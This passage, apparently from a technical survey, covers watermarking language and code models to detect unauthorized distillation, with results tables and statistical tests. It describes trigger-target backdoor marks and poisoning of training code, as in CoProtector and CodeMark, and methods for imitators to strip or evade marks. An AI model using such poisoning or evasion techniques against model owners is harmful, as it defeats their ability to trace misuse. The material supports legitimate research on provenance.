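| The preceding and following words | 1,296 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| Two preceding words and the following one | 46,656 | below 10⁻³ |

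The setting that fits the worked example above therefore gives the weakest evidence of copying.

### What CATER's students learned

With the default setting, CATER gives somewhat weaker evidence than the 2021 synonym rule. In translation, its p-value was below 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the 2021 rule, and in summarization it was below 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁸. Both methods had a BLEU score of 30.8, compared with 31.1 for a student of the unmarked teacher. A version of CATER that uses a word's role in the sentence, such as subject or object, gave weaker evidence, with p-values below 10⁻⁴ in translation and 10⁻² in summarization.

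Larger synonym groups helped, as they had in 2021. With four words per group instead of two, the translation p-value fell below 10⁻¹⁴. The mark also carried over to students trained to simplify or paraphrase text, with p-values below 10⁻⁶.

He and colleagues then tested students whose design differed from the teacher's. The teachers were mBART for translation and BART for summaries. Students with the same design as their teacher gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ for translation and 10⁻⁵ for summaries. A standard Transformer and the older ConvS2S each gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ for translation and 10⁻³ for summaries. When the imitator queried a translation teacher with other text instead of its own training sentences, the p-values were below 10⁻⁵ for talks and 10⁻⁶ for legal texts.

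CATER sets the expected hit rate more carefully than the fixed method did, by counting how often the teacher's training text already follows the rules. Even so, He and colleagues report only that the p-value was above 0.01 for several of the unmarked translation students, so some may have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05. They warn that an API owner could use CATER to sue innocent competitors, and suggest that courts require something like p < 10⁻⁶. None of the BART and mBART experiments is reported to meet that standard.

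The CATER paper tested one tool for removing the mark, ONION, which uses GPT-2 to find and delete words that look out of place in a sentence. In translation, ONION weakened the evidence from a p-value below 10⁻⁷ to one below 10⁻⁵, but the student's BLEU score fell from 30.8 to 27.0. In summarization, the p-value stayed below 10⁻⁷ while ROUGE-L fell from 31.2 to 25.9. An imitator would gain nothing from this. But ONION is designed to catch strange words planted in training data, and words like "area" and "region" aren't strange, so it was never a very dangerous attack on CATER.

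CATER's watermark is harder to find than the fixed rule, but it is also easier to lose when the imitator mixes in other data. CATER works only when more than half of the training data comes from the marked teacher, whereas He and colleagues had detected the fixed rule with about 10%. The fixed rule had an advantage in that comparison because it used groups of three words and CATER used pairs, but the gap is still large. He and colleagues attribute it to how little CATER changes the teacher's language, which hides the mark but also means that clean text tends to overwrite it. An imitator who writes or buys as much training data as it copies might escape detection without knowing that a watermark exists.

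### A wave in the probabilities

Another group of methods, first used on image classifiers, leaves synonyms alone and hides the mark in the model's probabilities. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) adds a wave to those probabilities, designed to survive when an imitator averages the answers of several teacher models. Averaging one marked teacher with seven unmarked ones makes the wave an eighth as high but doesn't change its frequency. If the mark were a few wrong answers planted in one teacher's output, the other teachers' correct answers would outweigh them in the average. Charette and colleagues could reliably detect the wave from 100 usable answers with one teacher and from 1,000 with eight.

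Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, adapted the idea to models that label text. The owner picks a target label, such as "negative" for film reviews, and a secret frequency f. A secret function g gives each input x a number between 0 and 1, which depends on one of its tokens. If the model's probability for the target label is p, the API changes it to

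p̂ = [p + ε(1 + cos(f · g(x)))] / (1 + 2ε),

where ε sets the strength of the mark. The other labels get a wave of the opposite sign, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and f = 16, which gives about two and a half waves as g goes from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.6 then rises to 0.71 at the top of the wave and falls to 0.43 at the bottom. To someone without the key, this looks like ordinary variation between inputs. The owner can reveal the wave by sorting the suspect's answers by g(x).

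To measure it, the owner uses the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy for finding regular cycles in unevenly spaced observations. It shows how strongly the answers oscillate at each frequency. The score is the average strength near f divided by the average strength at all other frequencies, so a model that wasn't trained on the owner's outputs should have a low score.

The test separated every copy from every innocent model on the four tasks Zhao and colleagues tried: judging film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, labelling parts of speech and finding names. For each task, they trained 10 copies of the marked model and 20 innocent models, half of which had learned from the unmarked version. Every innocent model scored below 5 and every copy above 16. They also tried DeepJudge, which measures how similarly two models behave. It did well on the first two tasks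 but often failed on the others, because some innocent models resembled the teacher as closely as the copies did.

The wave can change an answer, but mostly when the model was unsure anyway. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with two labels and well-calibrated probabilities, expected accuracy falls by no more than

τ(0.5 + ε) · P(0.5 − ε ≤ p ≤ 0.5 + ε),

where τ is the share of inputs that the owner marks. If the owner marks half of them at ε = 0.2, and the model is this unsure about 5% of inputs, the loss is at most 1.75 percentage points. On film reviews, accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.5%.

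This assumes that the API returns probabilities. An imitator could then keep only the top label for each input, which would erase most of the wave. The API could instead return a single label, drawn at random according to the marked probabilities. The wave survives in the average of many labels, but the API sometimes returns the less likely label, which lowered accuracy on film reviews to 88.4%. Few customers would accept that loss of accuracy for a watermark. Zhao and colleagues add that the test works poorly if the imitator makes only a few queries or mixes in a lot of other data.

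### GINSEW: the same wave in generated text

A chatbot has tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of a few labels. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, by the same three researchers, deals with this by dividing the vocabulary at random into two equal groups. The method, GINSEW, calculates the total probability Q₁ of the tokens in group 1 and applies the wave to it:

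Q̃₁ = [Q₁ + ε(1 + cos(f · g(x)))] / (1 + 2ε).

Group 2 gets the opposite wave. GINSEW then raises or lowers all tokens in a group by the same proportion. It computes g(x) from the prompt's second token, so the whole answer favors the same group.

Suppose each group has half of the probability, and group 1 includes "great" at 20% and "excellent" at 15%. With ε = 0.2, the group's share varies between 36% and 64% from prompt to prompt. At the top of the wave, "great" has 25.7% and "excellent" 19.3%; at the bottom, they have 14.3% and 10.7%. The ratio between the two words stays the same, and the ups and downs nearly cancel over many prompts, so a count of word frequencies would show little.

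Zhao, Wang and Li compared GINSEW with CATER and fixed synonyms on two translation datasets and on a task of writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story. For each method they trained 20 copies and 30 innocent models and ranked them by the strength of the mark. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if every copy ranks above every innocent model and about 44 for a random order. The second figure in each cell is the result after an attack that randomly swaps words within 50 pairs of synonyms.

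| Method | IWSLT14 translation | WMT14 translation | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed synonyms | 100; 63.1 | 100; 62.3 | 100; 59.6 |
| CATER | 76.4; 68.5 | 78.3; 63.1 | 83.2; 64.2 |
| GINSEW | 100; 87.7 | 100; 86.9 | 100; 93.2 |

The attack gets around CATER's theorems because an imitator who randomises every likely pair doesn't need to know which rules are real. He et al. had expected such brute force to ruin the copy, but it lowered the copy's score by only about one BLEU point.

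CATER's scores before the attack are surprisingly low for a method with p-values below 10⁻⁷. One reason may be that the comparison ranked models by hit rate alone, regardless of how many marked words each rate was based on. The researchers were also running a competitor's method and may not have found its best settings. GINSEW's perfect scores also need some caution, because a test that flags none of 30 innocent models could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 10%.

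The main GINSEW test also requires the suspect's token probabilities. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* assumes that an arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement agency, can inspect both models. Without that access, the owner can record whether each token of the suspect's text belongs to group 1 and look for the wave in the resulting 1s and 0s. In one trial, this method scored 8.35, above the main test's threshold of 5 but below the scores of roughly 18 to 23 obtained from probabilities on the same translation task. A trial on a single student is weak evidence of how often text alone would be enough.

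A small student model can lose the watermark but keep most of its quality. Detection was perfect for pretrained models and for Transformers with four or six layers in each half. For a Transformer with two layers, precision fell to 64.4 in translation and 53.7 in story writing, not far above chance, but its BLEU score was still 33.2, compared with 34.2 for the six-layer model. The researchers suggest that small models have too few parameters to learn the hidden signal. If so, the hardest imitators to catch are those who want a cheap model for a narrow task, which is a common reason to copy one. The researchers tried only five designs, while *Watermark Basins* (2026), a study of detection with a later kind of watermark, covers 24.

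Diluting the data works against GINSEW as it does against CATER. Detection was strong when at least half of the training data came from the marked teacher, but the researchers acknowledge that it gets worse when the marked share is small. They also found no clear peak when ε was below 0.1, so the owner can't make the mark much weaker than it was in these experiments.

GINSEW badly damaged the text when it was used on a larger model. Pang and colleagues applied it to a general-purpose chatbot, InternLM, and trained a student on the answers. The watermark carried over to the student, with a p-value of 7.25 × 10⁻⁷. But the teacher's marked text had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, of 298. Text from the other methods compared scored between 3 and 7. Pang and colleagues were promoting their own watermark, which had the lowest perplexity, but unfavourable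 settings for GINSEW alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

GINSEW's formula suggests a cause. After "the United States of", a good model gives "America" a probability of nearly 100%. If "America" is in group 2, the words in group 1 might have a total probability of 1%, and all of them would be wrong. With ε = 0.2, GINSEW raises that total to 29% at the top of the wave and to 15% on average. The translation experiments mostly avoided this problem because they searched for the most probable sentence, which would still contain "America". A chatbot that picks each word at random according to these probabilities would get the phrase wrong about one time in seven.

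## 2022 to 2026: Synonyms in program code

Program code is full of places like the one after "the United States of", where only one token is right. Python requires a colon after `try`, for example, and any other token stops the program from running. An odd word does less harm in prose, because people can usually still understand the sentence.

*Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) uses entropy to measure how much choice a model has at different kinds of token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On one set of Python problems, average entropy was 0.46 for spaces and line breaks, 0.63 for operators such as +, 0.78 for delimiters such as brackets and colons, and 1.11 for tokens outside the syntax, such as variable names.

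Programmers still have some freedom, because most languages offer several ways to do the same thing. *CodeGenGuard* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023), two papers on watermarking code, use pairs like these:

| Usual form | Equivalent form | Why they match |
|---|---|---|
| `print(x)` | `print(x, flush=False)` | `flush` is False unless the programmer changes it |
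| `range(x)` | `range(0, x)` | Counting starts at 0 anyway |
| `x = []` | `x = list()` | Both create an empty list |
| `a += 1` | `a = a + 1` | Both add 1 to a number |

These pairs are easy to get wrong. The experiments in *CodeMark* replace `print(x)` with `print(x, flush=True)`. Both print the same text, but the second makes Python send it out immediately, which can slow down a program that prints a lot. *CodeGenGuard* lists `isinstance(x, int)` and `type(x) == int` as equivalent. If `x` is `True`, which Python treats as a kind of integer, the first gives `True` and the second gives `False`.

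### Marking the answers of a code model

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Large Language Model-Based Code Generation APIs via Watermarks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the synonym method to a model that writes code. The model produces a program as usual, and the API then replaces some tokens with "token synonyms" so that certain forms appear more often than they otherwise would.

Li and colleagues designed six watermarking schemes, each based on a different kind of synonym, and turned them into more than 30 rewriting rules. To check whether a model is a copy, they query it remotely and apply statistical tests to the code it generates. They tested this on code generators fine-tuned from CodeT5 and CodeBERT, two models pre-trained on code, and report that the watermarks identified copies without interfering with normal use.

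Yang and colleagues later tried the method, under the name ToSyn, on two other models. The marked code solved nearly as many programming problems as the unmarked code. The largest drop was from 21.5% to 18.7%, and in one case the score stayed the same. Equivalent code would pass the same tests, so the drop comes from either chance or faulty rewrites.

To test for such a mark, the owner has to know how often a model that hasn't copied uses each form. The 2021 synonym test assumed that a model uses all the words in a group equally often, which can be badly wrong for code. When Yang and colleagues prompted two unmarked models to create an empty list, the models wrote `list()` only 14 or 15 times in 100.

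Suppose the owner's key favours `[]`, and a model that did not copy writes it in 85 cases out of 100. If the owner assumes a rate of one-half, the p-value is below one in a trillion, and the test wrongly flags the model as a copy. The same assumption can also make the test miss a real copy. If the key favours `list()`, a student model that writes it 30 times in 100 is not flagged, because 30 is below the expected 50. But if models that did not copy write `list()` only 15% of the time, a count that high would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 trials.

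### An imitator who knows the schemes

According to Li and colleagues, even an imitator who knows all six schemes can hardly remove the marks without making the copy much less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested their own mark in a similar way, using Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns, to find and delete anything that might be a marked form. This defeated the test in five of eight cases, but it also deleted working code, and for one model the share of problems solved fell from 39.5% to 24.5%.

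But an imitator could rewrite the code instead of deleting it. Since `list()` and `[]` do the same thing, a short script can change every `list()` to `[]` before training, and the programs will still work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator could reverse all the common synonyms. They found more than 1,000 functions and settings in NumPy, a popular mathematics library, that allow such a rewrite, but only 34 had a frequency above 0.1% in a large collection of Python code. An imitator could write rules for those 34 in an afternoon. The loss of accuracy probably comes from deleting code, so an imitator who rewrote it instead would avoid most of the loss.

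### CoProtector: marks in published code

Another group of methods protects collections of code. Here, the publisher of the code wants to prove that somebody trained a model on it without permission.

In 2021 GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, and many programmers objected that the training ignored their licences. *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2021) offered them a tool that adds altered functions to a code repository. Some of these functions are meant to damage models trained on them. The tool might replace variable names with random words, or change the comment "save json file" to "delete json file". Other functions carry a watermark, which pairs a trigger with a target. In one version, the trigger is the word "watermelon" in a function's comment, and the target is the names "poisoning" and "protection" in its code. A model trained on enough of these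 functions learns to write the target when given the trigger.

CoProtector openly warns anyone collecting training data by adding a file called `.coprotector` to repositories. Some repositories can carry the warning without containing any altered code. The aim is to make skipping these repositories easier than cleaning them.

To test a suspect model, Sun and colleagues send it a set of prompts, then send the same prompts with the trigger added. A t-test checks whether the target's frequency differs between the two sets of answers. The answers without the trigger serve as the baseline, so nobody has to estimate how often an innocent model would write the target.

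The experiments covered writing, searching for and summarising Java code. When the altered functions amounted to 0.1% or 1% of the original data, the test always found the mark within 500 queries. Larger amounts sometimes made the mark harder to find. With half as many altered functions as original ones, or an equal number, the GPT-2 model wrote the target even without the trigger, so its answers with and without the trigger looked alike. An API that marks every answer would create the same problem, so its owner can't use this kind of test and needs an outside estimate of what models that weren't trained on its output write.

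### CodeMark: a trigger made of ordinary code

CodeMark's watermark is harder to notice than a comment about watermelons because its trigger and target are both existing code rewritten in an equivalent form. In one of its Python marks, the trigger is `list()` and the target is `range(0, x)`. Wherever a function creates an empty list and later counts up from zero, CodeMark rewrites both steps in these rarer forms. It leaves other functions unchanged. A model trained on the result learns that `range(0, x)` tends to follow `list()`, a pattern it would not find in ordinary code.

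To test a suspect model, Sun and colleagues take up to 1,000 of the marked functions and cut each one off just before the target. The model completes each function twice, first with `list()` and then with `list()` changed back to `[]`. If `range(0, x)` appears significantly more often after `list()`, they conclude that the model learned from the marked data. (They call this conclusion the null hypothesis, but the null hypothesis would normally be that the trigger makes no difference.) The prompts come from the marked data because code models often memorise parts of their training data.

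The researchers made two marks for Python and two for Java, and trained GPT-2 and CodeT5 on data containing each mark. The table gives the p-values when they marked every suitable function, 20% of the data, and 10% of the data.

| Trigger, then target | GPT-2 | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Python: `list()`, `range(0, x)` | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁶; 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁸; 0.002 | 0.002; 0.61; 0.82 |
| Python: `f.__call__()`, `print(x, flush=True)` | 8 × 10⁻¹³; 8 × 10⁻¹⁶; 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²¹⁵; 3 × 10⁻⁸; 0.04 |
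| Java: `x.size() == 0`, `null != x` | 1 × 10⁻⁴³; 1 × 10⁻⁴⁸; 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵; 1.00; 0.32 |
| Java: `new String("x")`, `indexOf(x, 0)` | 5 × 10⁻⁷; 0.03; 0.28 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰; 0.003; 0.17 |

With full marking, the test identified every marked model without flagging any unmarked ones, even though the first mark affected only 4,083 of 412,178 Python functions, about 1%. At the 10% level, the training data therefore contained roughly 400 marked functions.

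The results also varied by model and mark. GPT-2 learned the first mark extremely well, while CodeT5 barely learned it. Both models learned the second mark, but the evidence was stronger for CodeT5 with full marking and for GPT-2 at the 10% level. Sun and colleagues say they can't predict which marks a model will learn, and recommend using several at once. But with both Java marks in the data at the 10% level, CodeT5 showed no significant sign of either.

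Using several marks also raises the false-positive rate, because Sun and colleagues treat one significant result as enough evidence. With two independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, an innocent model has almost a 10% chance of being flagged by at least one.

CodeMark is also limited to code and leaves comments unchanged, so it doesn't directly suit models that summarise programs in English, which learn from both. For such models, *Beyond Dataset Watermarking* (2024) instead alters a rare token in the tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, so that a secret trigger produces a preset answer.

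*PuzzleMark* (2026), a newer dataset mark, uses Fisher's exact test, which works directly with counts of hits and misses. In tests on three code-completion models, every model trained on marked data had a p-value below 0.05, and every other model had one above it. The paper reports this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but, as with GINSEW, the tests included too few models trained without marked data to be sure.

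### Finding the marks in a dataset

Sun and colleagues asked 22 developers to look for suspicious code. Each developer had three minutes to examine ten short functions, and repeated the task twice after learning more about the watermarks. Before they knew about the watermarks, they flagged 16% of the CodeMark functions and 28% of the unmarked ones. Once they knew how both methods worked, they flagged 71% of the CoProtector functions, 16% of the CodeMark functions and 11% of the unmarked ones.

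This shows that a person reading a few functions is unlikely to notice CodeMark. But an imitator has the whole dataset and can count how often `range(0, x)` follows `list()`. Thousands of programs with that pattern would be suspicious, even though `range(0, x)` is normal in any single program.

The researchers also tried two standard programs for finding planted training examples, both of which look for examples that a model represents internally in an unusual way. One threw away more than a fifth of the data but still left enough marked functions for the test to succeed. The other caught at most 5% of the marked functions.

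DeCoMa, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), is better suited to the job. Yang and colleagues say it reduces code to abstract templates and looks for unusual pairs of patterns. CodeMark depends on creating an unusual pair, so it is an obvious target. Li's marks don't rely on pairs, but they change how often each form appears, which an imitator could look for by comparing marked code with ordinary code. In *CODEIP*, Guan, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider fixed code synonyms of both kinds easy to spot.

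### Does the mark reach a copied model?

CodeGenGuard is for owners who release their model's weights. It trains the model to use a rare form, such as `print(x, flush=False)`, only after a secret trigger of eight tokens that looks like scrambled code. Yang and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 functions containing the rare form and 95,000 ordinary ones. At the same time, they trained a second model to imitate the first and adjusted the trigger until it worked on both, so it should also work on an imitator's copy.

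Some forms are too rare for the model to learn. Few programmers write `round(x, ndigits=None)`, for example, so CodeGenGuard adds it to existing functions inside a loop that runs zero times. This gives the model enough examples without changing what the functions do.

A small model called CodeGen-350M wrote the marked print statement in 75 of 100 tests with the trigger, and never without it. Yang and colleagues then trained students to match the token probabilities of marked teachers, and compared three kinds of mark. Each table cell gives the student's p-value, first for CodeGen-350M and then for DeepSeek-Coder-1B. A dash means the test returned no number.

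| Favoured form | Li and colleagues | CodeMark | CodeGenGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(x, flush=False)` | 2 × 10⁻²¹; 2 × 10⁻³² | –; 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴; 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| `range(0, x)` | 5 × 10⁻³³; 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.03; 0.07 | 5 × 10⁻⁵; 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| `list()` | 1 × 10⁻¹²; 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.32; – | 7 × 10⁻¹³; 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| `dict()` | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵; 1 × 10⁻²⁹ | –; – | 1 × 10⁻¹¹; 6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

Li's mark carried over to the students in every case. CodeMark's never reached the threshold of 0.01, but CodeMark was designed to show that a model had trained on a dataset, whereas these students learned from a model trained on one. It is unclear whether the students trained on the teacher's finished text or only matched its original probabilities. Li's method changes the finished text, so a student that only matched the probabilities would not have learned the mark.

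When Yang and colleagues trained the copied models further on unmarked code, Li's mark disappeared within a few passes over the data, while CodeGenGuard's lasted longer. They explain that a student of Li's API learns to use the rarer form all the time, so further training on ordinary code quickly restores the usual form. CodeGenGuard's students need to use the rare form only after the trigger, which ordinary code never contains.

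That same trigger makes CodeGenGuard a poor choice for an API. Yang and colleagues also trained students on the text that the marked models produced, without access to probabilities. The test failed every time, even though the students performed well. One scored 21.4 on BLEU, compared with 21.7 for its teacher. The imitator's prompts don't include the trigger, so the answers seldom include the rare form, and the student has few examples to learn it from.

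Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of copying takes a lot of computing time. It took about eight hours on one graphics card, compared with four for copying the probabilities. However, API customers often receive only text, and the owner's computers generate it. An owner who sells access to a code model therefore needs a mark that appears in ordinary answers, as Li's does, even though such a mark is easier to find and reverse.

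### Marking code as the model writes it

Li and colleagues, *CoProtector*, *CodeMark*, *PuzzleMark* and *CodeGenGuard* all test trained models. Much other research on code watermarks tests whether a particular model wrote a particular file, as a teacher might when checking homework. A mark that works well for this can still leave no trace in a model trained on the marked code, so results from that research don't automatically apply to tests of trained models.

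Many of these methods use the key to choose a green list, a set of tokens to make more likely at a given position. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, introduced SWEET, which favours green tokens only where entropy is high, meaning that several tokens are plausible. After `try`, the model gives nearly all the probability to a colon, so SWEET adds no bias there.

Kim and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest entropy were keywords such as `if`, `for` and `while`, whose entropy averaged 1.58 on one set of problems and 2.81 on another. A model may give several of these keywords similar probabilities at the start of a line, but they are not synonyms, and replacing one with another can change what the program does.

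The STONE method avoids marking syntax. At each step it draws a trial token. If this is a keyword, operator, type name, delimiter or space, STONE leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise it raises the probabilities of the green tokens. It then draws the token it will use. To test a file, STONE counts green tokens only among the tokens that aren't syntax.

Kim and colleagues compared STONE with SWEET and with a plain green list that marks every token. The first number in each cell is the share of generated programs that passed their tests. The second is the chance that a marked program gets a higher watermark score than one written by a person, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

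| Problems | Plain green list | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, MBPP+ | 0.499; 0.831 | 0.502; 0.867 | 0.571; 0.982 |
| Python, HumanEval+ | 0.573; 0.523 | 0.574; 0.710 | 0.587; 0.777 |
| C++ | 0.576; 0.621 | 0.584; 0.641 | 0.622; 0.729 |
| Java | 0.387; 0.546 | 0.413; 0.580 | 0.445; 0.721 |

STONE did better on both measures in all four cases. Its gain over SWEET in working programs was smallest on HumanEval+, where syntax made up only 12.6% of the tokens SWEET marked at its best setting.

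Detection was still fairly weak outside MBPP+. On HumanEval+, an unmarked program would score higher than a marked one more than a fifth of the time, so one file is not enough evidence to accuse anyone. Kim and colleagues used a stronger bias on MBPP+, which helps explain the better result there. An owner testing a student model could combine thousands of files, but this would help only if the student had learned the mark. The experiments tested only the marked code, not models trained on it.

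*Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Guo and Cheng, 2025) uses a program's syntax tree, which represents how its parts fit together, to find parts that can safely change. The system learns during training how to place the mark and uses the surrounding code to decide which tokens go on the green list.

*ACW* (2024) marks code after the model has generated it, using a set of rewrites that preserve the code's behavior. Each rewrite is chosen so that applying it a second time changes nothing. Anyone who knows the rewrites can check a file by applying them again. If the code changes, it did not have the full mark.

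### Renaming and restructuring

*PromptMark* (2026) puts its mark in the first letters of identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. Many names are possible, because `total`, `amount` and `sum_so_far` can all name the same variable. But names are also easy to change, since most code editors can rename a variable throughout a program with one command. For this reason, *MCGMark* (2024), a method for tracing malicious code to the model that wrote it, avoids names and comments. *MCGMark* reports embedding a mark in about 85% of cases with a limit of 400 tokens.

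Renaming also damages green-list marks. The green list at each position often depends on the previous token, so a new name changes both the token itself and the list for the next token. If a one-token name appears ten times, renaming it can disturb 20 positions. In practice, simple edits such as renaming variables or adding a print statement cause tests to miss noticeably more marked programs. Adding code that never runs, or wrapping part of the program in error handling, causes even more misses.

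An imitator could make such changes to every answer before training, but careless renaming can make the trained model worse. In the *CoProtector* experiments, Sun and colleagues replaced names in functions with random words and added these altered functions to an equal number of originals. The trained GPT-2 model's BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.193 to 0.147. To avoid this, the imitator would need sensible new names, and would probably have to pay for another language model to choose them. Changing `list()` back to `[]` needs only a simple rule and doesn't make the training data worse.

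## Testing a suspect model: binomial tests, Student's t-test and decoy keys

A suspect model's hit rate is weak evidence of copying until the owner knows what rate to expect from a model that didn't copy. The tests differ mainly in how they estimate that rate. An owner who assumes that models write `list()` as often as `[]` can accuse a model that was never trained on the owner's code, and prose watermarks carry the same risk.

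### Counting hits and comparing averages

The binomial test suits an owner who knows in advance how often unrelated text will match the watermark by chance. For example, if the key randomly picks a quarter of the vocabulary as its green list, about a quarter of the tokens in unrelated text should be green.

A t-test needs no known rate, because it compares the averages of two sets of answers. One set might come from the suspect and the other from a model that the owner knows to be clean. Or both might come from the suspect, with a trigger in half of the prompts, as in CoProtector. The owner works out the hit rate of each answer, then the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of each set of n answers. Student's version of the test is

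t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

("Student" was the pen name of the statistician William Gosset and doesn't refer to student models.) The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, which is how much the difference between the averages would typically vary by chance.

Suppose the suspect's hit rate averages 0.62 over 200 answers, a clean model's averages 0.50 over another 200, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in both sets. The standard error of the difference is 0.025, so t = 0.12/0.025 = 4.8. A difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about twice in a million trials (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶).

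That calculation treats the answers as independent. If the prompts are alike or the models repeat stock phrases, 200 answers might carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error then doubles to 0.05, t falls to 2.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.02.

Student's version also assumes that both sets vary equally. Welch's version keeps the two standard deviations separate:

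t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The p-value comes from a t distribution, whose shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom. For Student's test this is n₁ + n₂ − 2. For Welch's it is

(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)].

The two versions agree in the example above. Suppose instead that the owner has only 20 short answers from the suspect, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and 200 long ones from the clean model, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With the same averages, Student's test gives t = 3.4 and a p-value just under 0.001, because the shared estimate of s comes mostly from the 200 less variable answers. Welch's gives t = 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.2. Owners will often have fewer answers from the suspect than from their own models, so Welch's version is the safer choice.

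A small p-value from either version shows only that the two sets differ. If one innocent model uses the favoured words 2 percentage points more often than another, 7,200 answers from each are enough to give t = 4.8 again. CoProtector avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself.

### Why one in M + 1 can be the wrong rate

In their 2021 synonym test, He and colleagues assumed that an innocent model picks the favourite from a group of M + 1 words with probability 1/(M + 1). This is correct as an average over all possible keys. Suppose a model writes "great" 90% of the time and "outstanding" 10%. Half of all keys make "great" the favourite, so the model's hit rate is 90%, and the other half make "outstanding" the favourite, so its hit rate is 10%. The average is 50%, but the owner has only one key, which gives either 90% or 10%.

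When the text contains many different word groups, their high and low hit rates largely cancel. But with only ten equally common groups like this one, about one key in six favours the more common word in at least seven of them, which raises an innocent model's hit rate to 66% or more. For the earlier example of 33 hits in 40, the one-sided p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ if innocent models hit half the time, but about 0.055 if they hit 70% of the time.

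The assumed rate also explains most of the steep fall in p-value that He and colleagues reported for translation as they added substitutes. The last column below shows what would happen if the suspect's text stayed the same, with 27 hits among 30 listed words.

| Substitutes (M) | Assumed rate | Reported p-value | 27 hits in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | below 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1/3 | below 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
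| 3 | 1/4 | below 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 | 1/5 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 5 | 1/6 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The two columns fall at nearly the same pace, so the students may not have learned the mark any better with five substitutes than with one. The lower rate of 1/6 is also not always justified, because adding four more rare synonyms to the list barely changes how often an innocent model writes "great". If "great" accounts for most of the listed words a model writes and the key favours it, which happens for one key in six when M = 5, an innocent model would normally produce 27 hits in 30. When the key favours a rare synonym, the true rate is far below 1/6 and the p-value understates the evidence.

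He and colleagues checked their key against students of the unmarked teacher, whose hit rates were close to 1/(M + 1). For CATER, they counted the rate in the teacher's training text, which is better than assuming one, but a suspect that learned from different text may have a different rate.

### Repeated words

Repetition can make a p-value wrong even when the expected rate is right. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an unmarked text of 256 tokens about a genus of insects. A test for a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary gives it a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The list at each position depends on the two tokens before it, so whenever a sequence of three tokens repeats, its third token is either green every time or never green. Bulleted lists often cause the same problem.

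The remedy is to count each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that without this correction, the test flagged more unmarked text than its p-values implied. With the correction, the score needed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 was close to the theoretical value of 3.09 standard deviations, even for long texts.

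Repeats are a bigger problem in tests of models than in tests of documents, because the owner may need to score millions of tokens to find a faint mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* therefore requires the scored combinations to be distinct. It also excludes any combination that already appears in the prompt. Owners often use their own marked text as prompts because it is most likely to bring out a learned bias, but a model that has never seen the watermark can still repeat green phrases from that text.

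Removing repeats is sometimes not enough. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, point out that a key may happen to favour some of the most common word sequences in the language. This could raise the expected share of green tokens from 0.5 to 0.505. The excess would be well within ordinary variation in 10,000 tokens, where it is 50, but in a million tokens it would be 5,000, or ten standard deviations, and an innocent model would get a p-value below 10⁻²².

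To avoid such keys, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 for each combination of tokenizer and marking method, and kept the one whose p-values on 100 short unmarked texts were most evenly spread between 0 and 1. They then checked the chosen keys' false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. An owner has to do this before marking any outputs, and a key that works well on Wikipedia could still work badly on mathematics or code.

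Some marks make the usual test invalid whatever key the owner chooses. WaterMax generates several unbiased versions of each passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This favours passages in which the natural next word is green, so any competent model reading them will tend to predict green words. Fernandez and colleagues gave about 100,000 tokens of marked text to a model that had not trained on it. The test returned a p-value of 0.93 for text with an ordinary green-list mark and 10⁻⁶ for WaterMax text.

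### Comparing the suspect with innocent models

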